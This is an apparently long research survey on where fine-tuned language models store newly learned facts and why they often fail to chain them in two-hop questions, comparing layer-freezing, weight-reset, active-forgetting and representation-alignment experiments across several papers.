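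One two-hop question is "Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for?" Both facts needed to answer it are new, so such questions are neither first-hop nor second-hop implications. They are a harder test of storage because the model has to combine two facts it learned in the same round of fine-tuning.

Among the Narrative-trained models, the 70B did worse than the 8B on all four of the harder tasks. Size wasn't the only difference between them, though, because Zhang and colleagues trained every weight of the 8B model but used LoRA on the 70B, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them.

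The multiple-choice scores deserve the least weight. Two of the three Referencing templates are themselves multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues note in an appendix that a model trained on such a template will score close to 100%, which makes the result meaningless. They also used multiple-choice accuracy to choose the learning rate and number of epochs for every condition. The two-hop questions don't have the first problem, since no Referencing template chains two facts. There are only 20 of them, one per country, so each is worth five points in a single run, but a gap of 54 points is still far too large to be noise.

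These scores are surprisingly high, given that the models Balesni and colleagues trained couldn't chain two invented facts from separate documents. Guessing among 20 animals would score about 5%, so even the Narrative-trained models must sometimes have chained two new facts or reached the answer another way. The small set of possible answers and the five solved examples may have made the task easier. Referencing text may also have given the models practice at retrieving a fact and then using it in a further step. A model's failure to chain facts learned from plain statements therefore doesn't show that it can't chain new facts at all.

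#### Reverse questions

A reverse question names the tail entity and asks for the head, for example "Which country has Copperton as its capital?" Models often fail such questions completely after training on a fact in only one direction, which is called the *reversal curse*. The models here, though, had practice in both directions. Most of the Narrative templates for capitals put the city before the country ("Copperton is the capital of Andoria"), and about a third of those for animals put the animal before the city. LLaMA 3 8B still got only 52.5% of the reverse questions right.

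The model may have reached 97.5% after Referencing training by storing each fact twice, once in each direction, rather than in a single form that works both ways. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse by hiding words and making the model fill them in. When they never made the model predict the entity that a reverse question asks for, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they ran this test. Even in models that overcame the curse, the internal representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, which suggests that the models had stored two separate entries. Referencing text also makes the model predict a country after reading a list that includes its capital, so it could have created a separate reverse entry in the same way. The training data can matter as much as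 the training method. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports overcoming the curse in ordinary next-word predictors just by adding regularisation to the data.

#### Real facts

The advantage of Referencing text is smaller for real facts. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on MQuAKE-T, the part of the MQuAKE benchmark that covers facts recently added to Wikipedia. On multi-hop questions, LLaMA 3 8B scored 27.4% before fine-tuning, 61.3% after training on the original direct statements and 74.6% after training on Referencing text. The 70B model scored 49.7%, 77.9% and 85.7% respectively. Single-hop accuracy was about 98% with either kind of text.

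The 8B model could already answer 81.3% of the single-hop questions before fine-tuning, so many of the facts weren't new to it. Fine-tuning raised multi-hop accuracy much more than single-hop accuracy, perhaps because it made familiar facts easier to use. The multi-hop score also combines questions in which the trained fact is the first link with questions in which it comes later, and the argument from layer order predicts different results for the two.

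### Where each kind of training put the facts

Zhang and colleagues then reset weights to find out which layers the answers depended on. In one series, they returned the first layer to its pretrained weights, then the first two, and so on to the top. In the other, they started with the last layer and worked down. The score at each step measures how well the model does with only the weight changes in the layers not yet reset. A range of layers matters most if the score falls sharply there in both series.

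| Training text | Simple questions depend mainly on | Multiple choice depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | the middle layers | the lowest third |
| Referencing | the lowest third | the lowest third |

The lowest third of layers is about the first 10 of 32 in LLaMA 3 8B and the first 26 of 80 in the 70B model. Performance on indirect reasoning and two-hop questions also depended on these layers, in cases where a model did well enough for a reset to be informative.

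Zhang and colleagues infer that co-occurrence statistics are stored in the middle layers and factual associations in the lowest third. On their account, Narrative training produces plenty of co-occurrence statistics but only weak factual associations, which is why resetting the middle layers destroyed simple recall but did not affect multiple-choice performance. They note that knowledge editing also tends to work best in the lower layers, though a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stored a fact.

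The contrast is between lower and middle layers, and neither kind of text led the model to store the facts mainly in the last layers. Feng and colleagues, who count the first 24 of OLMo-7b's 32 layers as early, would count both the lowest third and most of the middle as early. The experiment therefore doesn't show that early storage generalises and late storage doesn't, at least as Feng and colleagues define early and late.

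The two-hop result is also puzzling because the model has to recall the capital before the animal. If the lowest ten layers of LLaMA 3 8B held one copy each of the fact about Andoria's capital and the fact about Copperton's lions, each in a random layer, the capital would come in an earlier layer than the animal only 45% of the time. The Referencing-trained model got 92.5% right, so it could have stored the facts more than once, tended to store capitals in earlier layers than animals, or linked some countries directly to their animals in its lower layers. The weight resets can't distinguish these possibilities, because they show which layers matter but not what each layer contributes.

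### Active forgetting, and what happens when only the lower layers learn

Narrative text may teach a factual association that stays weak. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. The model learns co-occurrence statistics quickly, and these are enough to bring the loss down to its minimum. Almost no error is then left to drive further changes in the lower layers.

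Their remedy, *active forgetting*, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on Narrative text in the usual way.
2. Reset the upper two-thirds of the layers to their pretrained weights and keep the changes in the lowest third.
3. Fine-tune the whole model again on the same text.

The reset removes most of what the model was using for simple recall, so the loss jumps and gives the lower layers a training signal again. The reset was compared with ordinary fine-tuning and with a control that trained only the lowest third of the layers.

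| Training on direct statements | Country-city-animals, multiple choice | Country-city-animals, two-hop | MQuAKE-T, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, all layers | 58.2 | 38.8 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, lowest third only | 51.2 | 40.5 | 59.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, active forgetting | 71.3 | 51.2 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, all layers | 42.5 | 35.0 | 77.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, lowest third only | 41.0 | 36.7 | 74.9 |
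| LLaMA 3 70B, active forgetting | 67.3 | 46.2 | 80.1 |

Active forgetting helped both models on every test of inference. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gains, since ordinary fine-tuning could already run for up to 20 epochs and Zhang and colleagues kept the setting that did best on multiple choice. But the gains are modest. The 8B model rose from 38.8% to 51.2% on two-hop questions, a difference of two or three questions out of 20, and remained far below the 92.5% it reached with Referencing text. Its gain on MQuAKE-T, about five points, is smaller but more reliable, because the standard deviation over three runs was only 0.6. On questions about 1,000 ordinary Wikipedia articles, it improved only from 30.9% to 33.0%.

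The control, which trained only the lowest third of the layers, matters more for the question of depth. It made almost no difference to two-hop accuracy and slightly lowered the MQuAKE-T scores, while simple recall of the invented facts stayed at 100%. Storing a fact in those layers therefore does not seem to be enough to make it usable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when only the lower layers can change, they learn the co-occurrence statistics themselves.

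A new fact can be stored in the lower layers and still be hard to use. After active forgetting, the model had weight changes at every depth, and it did better than the model whose changes were all in the lowest third. In the weight resets, storage in the lower layers and good generalisation occurred together, but Referencing text may have produced both. The control also doesn't show whether training the lower layers helps with first-hop implications, because the Country-city-animals questions require combining two new facts.

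#### Facts that stop spreading

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, also found that learning stalls once the loss is close to zero. They trained six models on biomedical and academic facts written as direct questions and answers. The models memorised at least 97% of the facts, but answered only 5–18% of questions that chained two of them.

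After every epoch, they copied the head entity's vector from each layer into every other layer, much as in back-patching, and checked whether this corrected a wrong answer. Copying rarely helped before the model had memorised a fact. Once it had, copying between certain layers produced the right answer even though a normal run still failed. With more training, this worked for more pairs of layers, including pairs that were closer together. In successful cases, the model eventually answered correctly without copying. In the others, progress stopped before that point because the loss had become too small to change the weights much.

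Choosing the most effective layers raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on the biomedical chains from 7.8% to 44.0%. Copying a vector for an unrelated fact raised accuracy only to 15.0%. The 44.0% figure is an upper limit, as with back-patching.

The vectors that helped when copied into the middle layers came from two groups of layers, one early and one late. Dai and colleagues conclude that models store new facts in early and late layers but do the reasoning in between. This seems to conflict with the idea that facts in the lowest third are the usable ones, but the two experiments measure different things. Resetting weights tests where the weights changed, whereas copying a vector tests where the information is available while the model runs. A fact retrieved by changed weights in layer 5 can still be present in the vector at layer 25.

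Dai and colleagues also kept the learning going without a reset by adding a second loss, which pulls the head entity's vector at the network's halfway point towards its vector three-quarters of the way up. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in relative terms in two LLaMA models, and it kept rising after the models had memorised the facts. This is good evidence that a vanishing loss is part of the problem, and it shows that a model can learn to use a fact better when extra training acts on the middle of the network.

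### Failing to store a fact or failing to retrieve it

The distinction between co-occurrence and association may not be sharp. Huang and colleagues proved that a one-layer attention model trained by gradient descent readily links facts to their implications *because* they co-occur in the training data. On that account, co-occurrence is itself a source of generalisation. Co-occurrence also helps models learn the facts themselves. In *Rewriting History* (2025), replacing some pretraining documents with others in which a fact's two entities appear together improved the model's accuracy on those facts in every case tested.

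Alternatively, Narrative-trained models may store the fact adequately but be unable to retrieve it when the request has an unfamiliar form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated storage from retrieval by training in two stages. One copy of Pythia-410M, a small model, was trained on 1,000 invented capitals in five forms, including questions and commands, while another copy was trained on the same capitals only as statements. Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

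Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly all the new facts. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy with varied early training answered 97.7% correctly and the other answered none correctly. Training four times as long on the statements didn't help. Early training helped even when it didn't involve true facts about capitals. Training on currencies raised accuracy on the same prompt to 90%, and training on capitals paired with the wrong countries raised it to 64%.

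The copy that scored zero had still learned the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced a single vector, the one just before the answer, with the vector the model produced for "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. A wrong answer to one form of a question is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned the fact.

Referencing text might give models the same kind of practice, since two of its three templates are questions and all three require the model to use the fact to select something. Narrative text contains only statements. An unfamiliar form can't fully explain the gap, because the Narrative-trained models answered simple questions perfectly and every prompt included five solved examples. The models Zhang and colleagues used are also much larger than Pythia-410M, and larger models can already handle more forms of request. A useful control would be to train a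 model on Referencing text about one set of countries and then on Narrative text about another. If it could answer two-hop questions about the second set, the original failure would have had more to do with retrieval than with storage.

Practice can also come after memorisation. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models memorised 100 facts per relation by rote, then trained on a sample of them with more varied prompts. This helped them retrieve facts in response to prompts they hadn't seen. However, Mehri and Schütze (2026) found in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* that some facts a model can recall are more useful for further learning than others.

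Training on varied text also helps models draw implications from facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that combined the fact with ordinary knowledge, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. A strict score required the right conclusion, while a lenient score also accepted answers that merely stated the fact. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model stated the fact without reaching the right conclusion.

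The difference was 26–28 percentage points after training on the same statement repeated in two formats, but only 3–4 points after training on 24 varied examples, including questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. Some of those examples resembled the test questions, so O'Neill and colleagues also tried 24 varied prompts that asked only for recall or a paraphrase. The difference still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. The ten Narrative templates were varied too, but all were statements. Asking about a fact in many ways during training may achieve much of what Zhang and colleagues achieved with colours and decoy cities.

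## Fine-tuning only the early or only the late layers

Zhang and colleagues found that training only the lowest third of a model's layers hardly helped it to chain two new facts. Feng and colleagues used chains with only one new fact, and tested it separately as the first link and as the second. Facts learned only in the early layers worked well as first links and badly as second links, while the reverse was true of facts learned only in the late layers.

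### Twenty names and twenty cities

Feng and colleagues used OLMo-7b, which has 32 layers, at a checkpoint saved just before the last phase of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls to zero. They took 20 invented people with ordinary names, such as Grace Miller, and 20 real cities, each with its language and a landmark. They paired people with cities at random to make two datasets.

| Dataset | Trained fact | Tested implication |
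|---|---|---|
| First-hop | "Grace Miller lives in" → "Tokyo" | "The people in the city Grace Miller is from speak" → "Japanese" |
| Second-hop | "The mayor of Tokyo is" → "Grace Miller" | "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is" → "Grace Miller" |

The model saw each fact eight times, always in the same wording. The training loss counted only the answer, not the rest of the sentence. Feng and colleagues also froze the token embeddings and the final output matrix, so anything the model learned had to go into its 32 layers.

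They scored the model by *mean rank*. For each question $q_i$, they compared the probabilities of all 20 answers in the dataset and counted how many the model considered more likely than the right one, $a_i$:

$$r_i = \#\{a : p(a \mid q_i) > p(a_i \mid q_i)\}, \qquad \text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} r_i.$$

A model that always ranks the right answer first scores 0, and one that ranks the answers at random averages $(0 + 1 + \dots + 19)/20 = 9.5$. OLMo-7b scored between 9.10 and 9.50 before fine-tuning.

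Mean rank does not determine accuracy. If a model ranked the right answer first on a share $s$ of the questions and ordered the options at random on the rest, its mean rank would be $9.5(1-s)$, so a mean rank of 6.5 would correspond to an $s$ of about a third. But a model that always ranked the right answer second would have a mean rank of 1.0 and an accuracy of zero.

### Freezing layers during training

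In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues froze either the first 24 layers or the last 8 and fine-tuned the rest. The table gives mean ranks, so lower is better.

| Layers frozen during training | First-hop: direct recall | First-hop: implications | Second-hop: direct recall | Second-hop: implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
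| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Direct recall of the facts was perfect whichever layers were trained, but inferences from them were less reliable. With the first 24 layers frozen, the model could recall that Grace Miller lives in Tokyo but usually failed to infer that people where she lives speak Japanese. With the last 8 frozen, it could name the mayor of Tokyo but usually not the mayor of the city with the Senso-ji temple.

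Layer order explains both failures. If only the last 8 layers can supply "Tokyo" as Grace Miller's city, most of the layers that could have supplied the language have run before the model retrieves the city. The second-hop question doesn't mention Tokyo, so the model first has to identify the city from the temple. By then, it has already passed many of the layers that hold the new fact about the mayor.

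The difference in capacity between the blocks, 8 layers against 24, can't explain why each did better on one dataset. If the smaller block were just worse at learning facts, it should have done worse on every dataset, but it did better on second-hop implications (0.50 against 6.60).

The toy model from the start, with one copy of each fact at a random depth, correctly predicts the direction of these results. If the new fact is somewhere in the first 24 layers and the known fact is anywhere in the 32, the two facts are in a usable order for 62.5% of first-hop implications and 37.5% of second-hop ones. If the new fact is in the last 8 layers, they are in a usable order for 12.5% and 87.5%. By a rough conversion from mean ranks, OLMo-7b had learned 99% of first-hop implications and 31% of second-hop ones in the first case, and 32% and 95% in the second. The second-hop figures are close to the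 prediction, but both first-hop figures are well above it. Pretraining may have stored each city's language in several layers, some of them late, which would explain this.

Freezing the early layers also seems to have improved second-hop implications, from 1.80 to 0.50. When every layer could change, the early layers may have learned the mayors quickly and left little error for the late layers to correct. Freezing the early layers would then force the late layers to learn the facts properly. Active forgetting rests on a similar idea, although there the lower layers need more training.

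### Resetting layers after training

Freezing layers shows where a model can store a fact, but not where ordinary training stores it. To find that out, Feng and colleagues trained all the layers and then reset one block.

| Layers reset after training | First-hop: direct recall | First-hop: implications | Second-hop: direct recall | Second-hop: implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
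| First 24 | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |

Ordinary training put most of the knowledge about where people live into the first 24 layers. The changes to those layers alone were enough for perfect recall, while the changes to the last 8 alone gave only about half that. Facts about mayors were spread more evenly. The changes to either set of layers alone gave almost perfect recall, so the model seems to have stored many of these facts in both.

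Resetting the last 8 layers left recall of the mayors almost perfect (mean rank 0.10) but worsened the mean rank on second-hop implications from 1.80 to 6.30. Resetting the first 24 layers made recall slightly worse and hardly changed the results on implications. So the model relied almost entirely on the last quarter of the network to use a mayor's name as a second link, even though the earlier layers also stored the name. Testing only direct recall would make the changes in the late layers seem redundant.

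For first-hop implications, the resets are less informative than the freezing experiment. Resetting the first 24 layers raised the mean rank of the implications to 8.40, but it also removed about half of direct recall, and the model can't infer the implications of facts it has lost. The freezing experiment doesn't have this problem because direct recall stayed perfect.

A reset also combines layers that never trained together. During training, the last 8 layers adapted to the changed output of the first 24, so resetting the first 24 gives them input they were not trained on. Some of the lost recall may come from this mismatch rather than from missing facts. Conclusions about where facts are stored are safer when a reset does little damage, as with the last 8 layers and the first-hop dataset.

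### Limits of the layer split

The dataset is tiny. Every score in both tables is a multiple of 0.05, as expected from a single run on 20 questions. A mean rank of 1.80 is then 36 places in total, which two or three badly missed questions could account for, so the improvement from 1.80 to 0.50 might not appear in a repeat run. The main contrast, between 0.10 and 6.60, is much more likely to hold because the totals are 2 and 132 places.

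Feng and colleagues tried only one boundary, between layers 24 and 25. They chose it using extractive scores, which estimate how much each model component contributes to an implication, and they computed those scores on the same model and facts. The freezing experiment is a proper test of the prediction because it changes how the model learns, but it doesn't show that layer 24 is special. Training only the first 8 layers, or only the middle 16, would show whether usefulness as a first link declines steadily with depth or drops sharply at some point.

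The two datasets differ in the direction of the new fact as well as its position. In one, the model learns to go from a person to a city, and in the other from a city to a person. This is hard to avoid with invented people, because no fact the model already knows leads to an invented person such as Grace Miller. New facts linking two real entities would allow a cleaner comparison, because they could serve as first links in some questions and second links in others.

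The results also depend on the learning rate. At $10^{-5}$, OLMo-7b learned the facts as fully as at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the rate used in the main experiments, but did much worse on the implications. A failure to generalise at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence that the model or the layers can't support generalisation.

Feng and colleagues report results for fine-tuning the early and late layers separately only in OLMo-7b. They tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B with every layer trainable, and all three models could draw first-hop implications at some learning rates. The models did worse on second-hop implications, though still clearly better than before fine-tuning. This pattern would be expected if ordinary training favours the early layers in those models too, but the experiments didn't test where the facts were stored.

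*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) compares ways of changing single facts in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. One method, AlphaEdit, changes only early MLP layers. Models edited this way answered 46–53% of questions in which the changed fact was the first link, but only 2–12% when it was a later link and the question didn't name its subject. This gap is in the same direction as the one in OLMo-7b, although AlphaEdit is a specialised editing method and not ordinary training.

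Shi found the opposite with plain fine-tuning. Models correctly answered about 30% of first-hop implications and 81–89% of questions that ended in the new fact. I would not take the second figure as evidence of reasoning, because each model had learned only one or a few changed facts. A model taught that someone is a citizen of Japan may answer "Japan" to almost any similar question, which is right whenever the question ends in the new fact. This appears to have happened in Shi's experiments, where 25–56% of the wrong answers on first-hop implications were the newly taught word. Feng and colleagues trained the model on 20 facts together and made it choose among all 20 answers, so repeating one answer couldn't have helped.

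### Two new facts in one chain

Balesni and colleagues invented both facts in each chain. They wanted to know whether models have to write out their reasoning, because people can monitor only the reasoning they can read. One of their 693 chains might be "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, and the researchers tested whether the model could answer the two-hop question. Each fact and each form of the two-hop question had 30 wordings, making 68,580 questions and answers, which the open models saw once each.

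Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could usually chain them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The two were nearly identical throughout training. Even a slight preference for the right answers would have made their loss lower, so these models weren't close to answering correctly. Removing the two-hop examples from Llama's training data didn't change this result.

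These scores are far below the 50% benchmark for bad ordering alone, but Balesni and colleagues still tested layer order directly, by training Llama 3 8B in three stages:

1. Train layers 0–12 on the first facts (who is married to whom).
2. Train layers 12–24 on the second facts (who was born where).
3. Train all the layers on the two-hop questions from the 450 demonstrated chains.

The model went through the stages twice, to limit how much it forgot between them. Its loss on unseen two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. A comparison model went through the same stages with every layer trainable, and it failed too.

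This is good but not conclusive evidence that the right order isn't enough. Staged training made the model worse at recalling the separate facts, and the third stage could change any layer, so some facts may have moved to other layers. A weight reset would have shown whether they were still in the layers where Balesni and colleagues had put them.

The second facts may also have been placed too early. Layers 12–24 fall almost entirely within the block that Feng and colleagues call early, and in OLMo-7b new facts in that block worked badly as second links. But Biran and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the answer to a two-hop question first becomes readable at about layer 13.5, so a second lookup in layers 12–24 seems reasonable for this model. Putting the second facts in the last 8 layers would have settled whether the placement was too early.

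### Training the model to resolve the bridge entity

Balesni and colleagues also tried to train the first hop itself. When a question contained a description such as "Russ's spouse", they took the vector $h$ at the last token of the description, after layer 10 of Llama 3 8B, and added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}}.$$

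In one version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}}$ was low if the logit lens could read "Hay" from $h$. In the other, it was low if $h$ pointed in the same direction as the token embedding of "Hay".

Neither version helped. The models learned to produce the right vector for the training questions, where the extra loss fell to zero, but not for new ones. On the test questions, the logit-lens loss stayed around 10, which means the right name got a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The experiment can't show what would happen if a model resolved the bridge entity correctly on new questions, because none did. Balesni and colleagues also point out that their extra loss rewards the model for representing Hay but not for using Hay to look up a city.

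Chaining did work when both facts appeared in the same training document, but the model may not have been doing two lookups. A model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to go directly from Russ to Showing. When Balesni and colleagues put facts about ten other couples between the two halves of the chain, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss remained slightly better than chance.

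### When the model already knew one fact

The same team then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 datasets of about 20 facts each. The facts linked invented people to real things, as in "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". The team then asked the model 63 kinds of question that needed a second fact from pretraining, such as who created the language.

The models recalled more than 99% of the new facts and, when asked directly, about 65% of the old facts needed for the second hops. They answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps, which is about a third of the questions they could realistically have answered. Shi repeated the experiment with a slightly different version of the benchmark, and the models answered 17% of the two-hop questions out of a realistic maximum of 67%.

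These are all first-hop implications, so they don't show whether a model can use new facts as second links. The results also look much weaker than OLMo-7b's perfect score, but choosing among 20 languages is easier than producing a name or a year, and Feng and colleagues tested only one kind of first-hop question. Accuracy in the newer experiment varied a lot between kinds of question, so testing a single kind could easily give an unusually high or low score.

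Balesni and colleagues trained these models for 20 epochs at a much lower learning rate than before, and without paraphrases. In preliminary experiments, they found that none of these three differences explained why one new fact worked and two didn't, even though OLMo-7b had been very sensitive to the learning rate.

### Why one new fact can be easier to chain than two

Depth probably explains part of the difference. A well-known fact may have copies in many layers, so if a new fact is stored early, there is a good chance that a later layer holds a copy of the well-known fact that the model can combine with it. New facts have fewer copies, and if ordinary training puts most of them in the early layers, the second of two new facts will often not be stored late enough to be used after the first. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because some pairs would still be stored in the right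 order, and Balesni and colleagues found no sign that models combined two new facts even occasionally.

They suggest instead that the model represents the bridge entity in the wrong form. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to *produce* the word "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an *input*. This training doesn't force the internal state that leads to saying "Hay" to resemble the state that results from reading it. If the two states differ, the first lookup can succeed without producing a usable input for the second. Writing out the steps solves the problem because the model then reads the name it has just produced.

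Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found such a gap in small transformers trained from scratch. They trained a model on facts of the form $a \to b$ and $b \to c$, took the state it produced after processing $a$ and the first relation, and substituted it for $b$ in the second fact. The model could not produce $c$. They then added training examples in which the model had to repeat the bridge entity, $b \to b$. The model could then chain the facts without seeing any two-hop examples, at least when each entity had few relations. When they removed or corrupted some of the repetitions, accuracy fell roughly in proportion.

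Lin and colleagues think that pretraining provides a similar link, because ordinary text requires a lot of copying and restating. That might explain why a familiar bridge such as Scala works better than an invented one. But a pretrained model can also copy unfamiliar names, and the training answers for the invented couples repeated the name in the question ("Hay was born in Showing"), so practice at repeating a name is evidently not enough in a large model. In the simplest network that Lin and colleagues analysed, which has one layer, the repetitions worked by creating a direct link from $a$ to $c$, so they may not teach a model to do two lookups.

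#### A word to say or an entity to read

Shi provides stronger evidence that the form in which a large model represents the bridge entity matters. Shi took the state that Qwen2.5-7B has after reading the bridge entity's name in a neutral sentence and copied it into the end of the entity's description in a two-hop question. This raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% in models that had learned the new fact by ordinary fine-tuning or by several other methods. The second lookup still worked when the bridge entity was represented in the right form. In the unmodified model, a similar replacement helped in the early-to-middle layers but failed in the late ones.

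Shi then built this into a training method called LEGIBLE. It adds a loss that pulls the model's state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" towards its state after the word "Japan". In Llama 3 8B, the loss applies at layer 18 of 32, where the second lookup has nearly finished using the bridge. On the benchmark of invented people and real things, two-hop accuracy rose from 17% to 49%. The two extra losses that Balesni and colleagues had tried reached 17% and 22% at the same layer and position.

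The most convincing comparison varies only the target. On edited facts in three models, pulling the description towards the model's state when the new entity appears in its input gave 62–71% on first-hop implications. Pulling it towards the direction that makes the model output the entity's name gave 22–23%, and pulling it towards the token embedding gave 25–27%. So a model can have the right answer to the first hop, at a suitable depth, in a form that later layers can't use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a related problem in upper layers, which learn to turn the bridge entity into an output instead of reasoning about it.

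The mismatch also affects chains with one new fact, which is presumably why models answer only 17–30% of them correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference between these chains and those with two new facts may lie in the second lookup. Scala appeared in thousands of contexts during pretraining, so the layers that store its creator may respond to many imperfect versions of "Scala". Hay's birthplace appeared only in short sentences containing the word "Hay", so the model may need something very close to that word to retrieve it. Shi's experiments don't test this idea, since their bridge entities are all real.

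#### Two new facts that did combine

The number of new facts can't be what decides the matter, as a comparison of ordinary training results shows.

| Experiment | New facts in the chain | Bridge entity | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, invented couples | Both | Invented person | Chance |
| Dai and colleagues | Both | Real, such as a gene | 5–18% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Narrative text | Both | Invented city | 35–39% |
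| Zhang and colleagues, Referencing text | Both | Invented city | 81–93% |
| Balesni and colleagues, real things | First only | Real, such as a programming language | About 20% |
| Shi, edited facts | First only | Real, such as a country | About 30% |

The highest scores come from chains where both facts were new and the bridge entity was invented. With Referencing text, LLaMA 3 8B reached 92.5%. Part of the gap is probably due to scale. Country-city-animals has 40 facts and 20 possible animals, while the invented couples required 1,386 facts. Zhang and colleagues could also train for up to 20 epochs instead of one. These differences might explain the Narrative scores of 35–39%, but not the rise to 92.5% with Referencing text, because Narrative and Referencing texts cover the same facts.

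Referencing text may solve the problem of form. In the passages about colours, the model has to match the phrase "the capital city of Andoria" with the word "Copperton" earlier in the passage. It can do this most easily by making its state after the phrase resemble its state after "Copperton", which is close to what LEGIBLE trains directly. The two-hop question, "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?", then uses the same phrase.

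The invented couples came with two-hop examples too, but a model could memorise those, since the birthplace of Russ's spouse never changes. Copperton's colour changes from passage to passage, so memorising it doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues also gave the model this practice on the same facts they later tested, whereas Balesni and colleagues gave two-hop examples about one set of people and tested the model on another.

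This explanation makes depth and form hard to separate. Training on Referencing text put the facts in the lowest third of the layers, early enough to serve as the first links in a chain. But training those layers alone on Narrative text barely helped, so the form in which the model learned the facts must have mattered too. In the models that Dai and colleagues trained, copying the head entity's vector to another layer alone repaired some chains of two new facts, so at least some of the information those chains needed was already present in a usable form, but at the wrong depth.

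A direct test would be to teach a model two new facts about a familiar bridge, for example that John Doe lives in Tokyo and that Tokyo's new mascot is a heron. If the model could chain these but not the facts about Russ and Hay, the unfamiliar bridge would be the main obstacle. If it failed at both, the problem would more likely be how fine-tuning stores the second fact in a chain, and the obvious thing to try would be fine-tuning only the last 8 layers on the mascot fact.

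## Which components store a new fact and how others learn to use it

Freezing blocks of layers shows that depth matters, but it does not identify which components are involved. The first 24 layers of OLMo-7b contain 24 MLPs and hundreds of attention heads, and many of them may play no part in storing or using the fact of where Grace Miller lives. Before freezing any layers, Feng and colleagues had scored each MLP and attention head for its part in drawing an implication. They based the scores on a framework they call *extractive structures*, which describes how a model can use a fact from one sentence to complete a different one. The framework also led them to a theory of how models acquire this ability.

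### Upstream, informative and downstream components

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the model now has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". Feng and colleagues divide the work among three groups of components:

1. *Upstream components* process the tokens "John" and "Doe" and produce an internal representation of the person.
2. *Informative components* take in this representation and, because fine-tuning changed their weights, output a representation of Tokyo.
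3. *Downstream components* take in the representation of Tokyo and output "Japanese".

Only the informative components need new weights, because the model could already process names and infer Japanese from Tokyo. Fine-tuning also changes the other components' weights, but on this account those changes hardly affect the answer.

Weight changes from fine-tuning are often *low-rank*, which means that they affect a component's output only if its input lies at least partly along a few particular directions. If no upstream component produces such an input, the new fact stays in the weights unused.

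A component's role depends on the fact and the question. Suppose the new fact is that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and the question asks for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. The components that map the temple to Tokyo are now upstream, and those that map Tokyo to its mayor are the informative components.

### Scoring each component

In this framework, a component is an MLP or an attention head at one layer and one token position. An MLP has the same weights at every position, so "the layer 10 MLP at 'Doe'" refers to what those weights compute at that token.

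Each score measures how an intervention changes the *reward* $R$, which is the log probability of the first token of the correct answer. For a component $C$ in the pretrained model, let $W_C$ be its weights, $z_C$ its input and $y_C = f_C(z_C, W_C)$ its output. A prime marks the value after fine-tuning, and $R[v \leftarrow v']$ is the reward when $v'$ replaces $v$.

To test whether $C$ holds the new fact, give it its fine-tuned weights and leave the rest of the model as it was. The change in reward is the informative score:

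$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R.$$

To test whether $C$ processes the fact after another component has retrieved it, keep its old weights but feed it the input it would get in the fine-tuned model. This gives the downstream score:

$$D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R.$$

The upstream score starts from the component's importance, which is how far the reward falls when a constant $y^*_C$ (its average output over the dataset) replaces its output:

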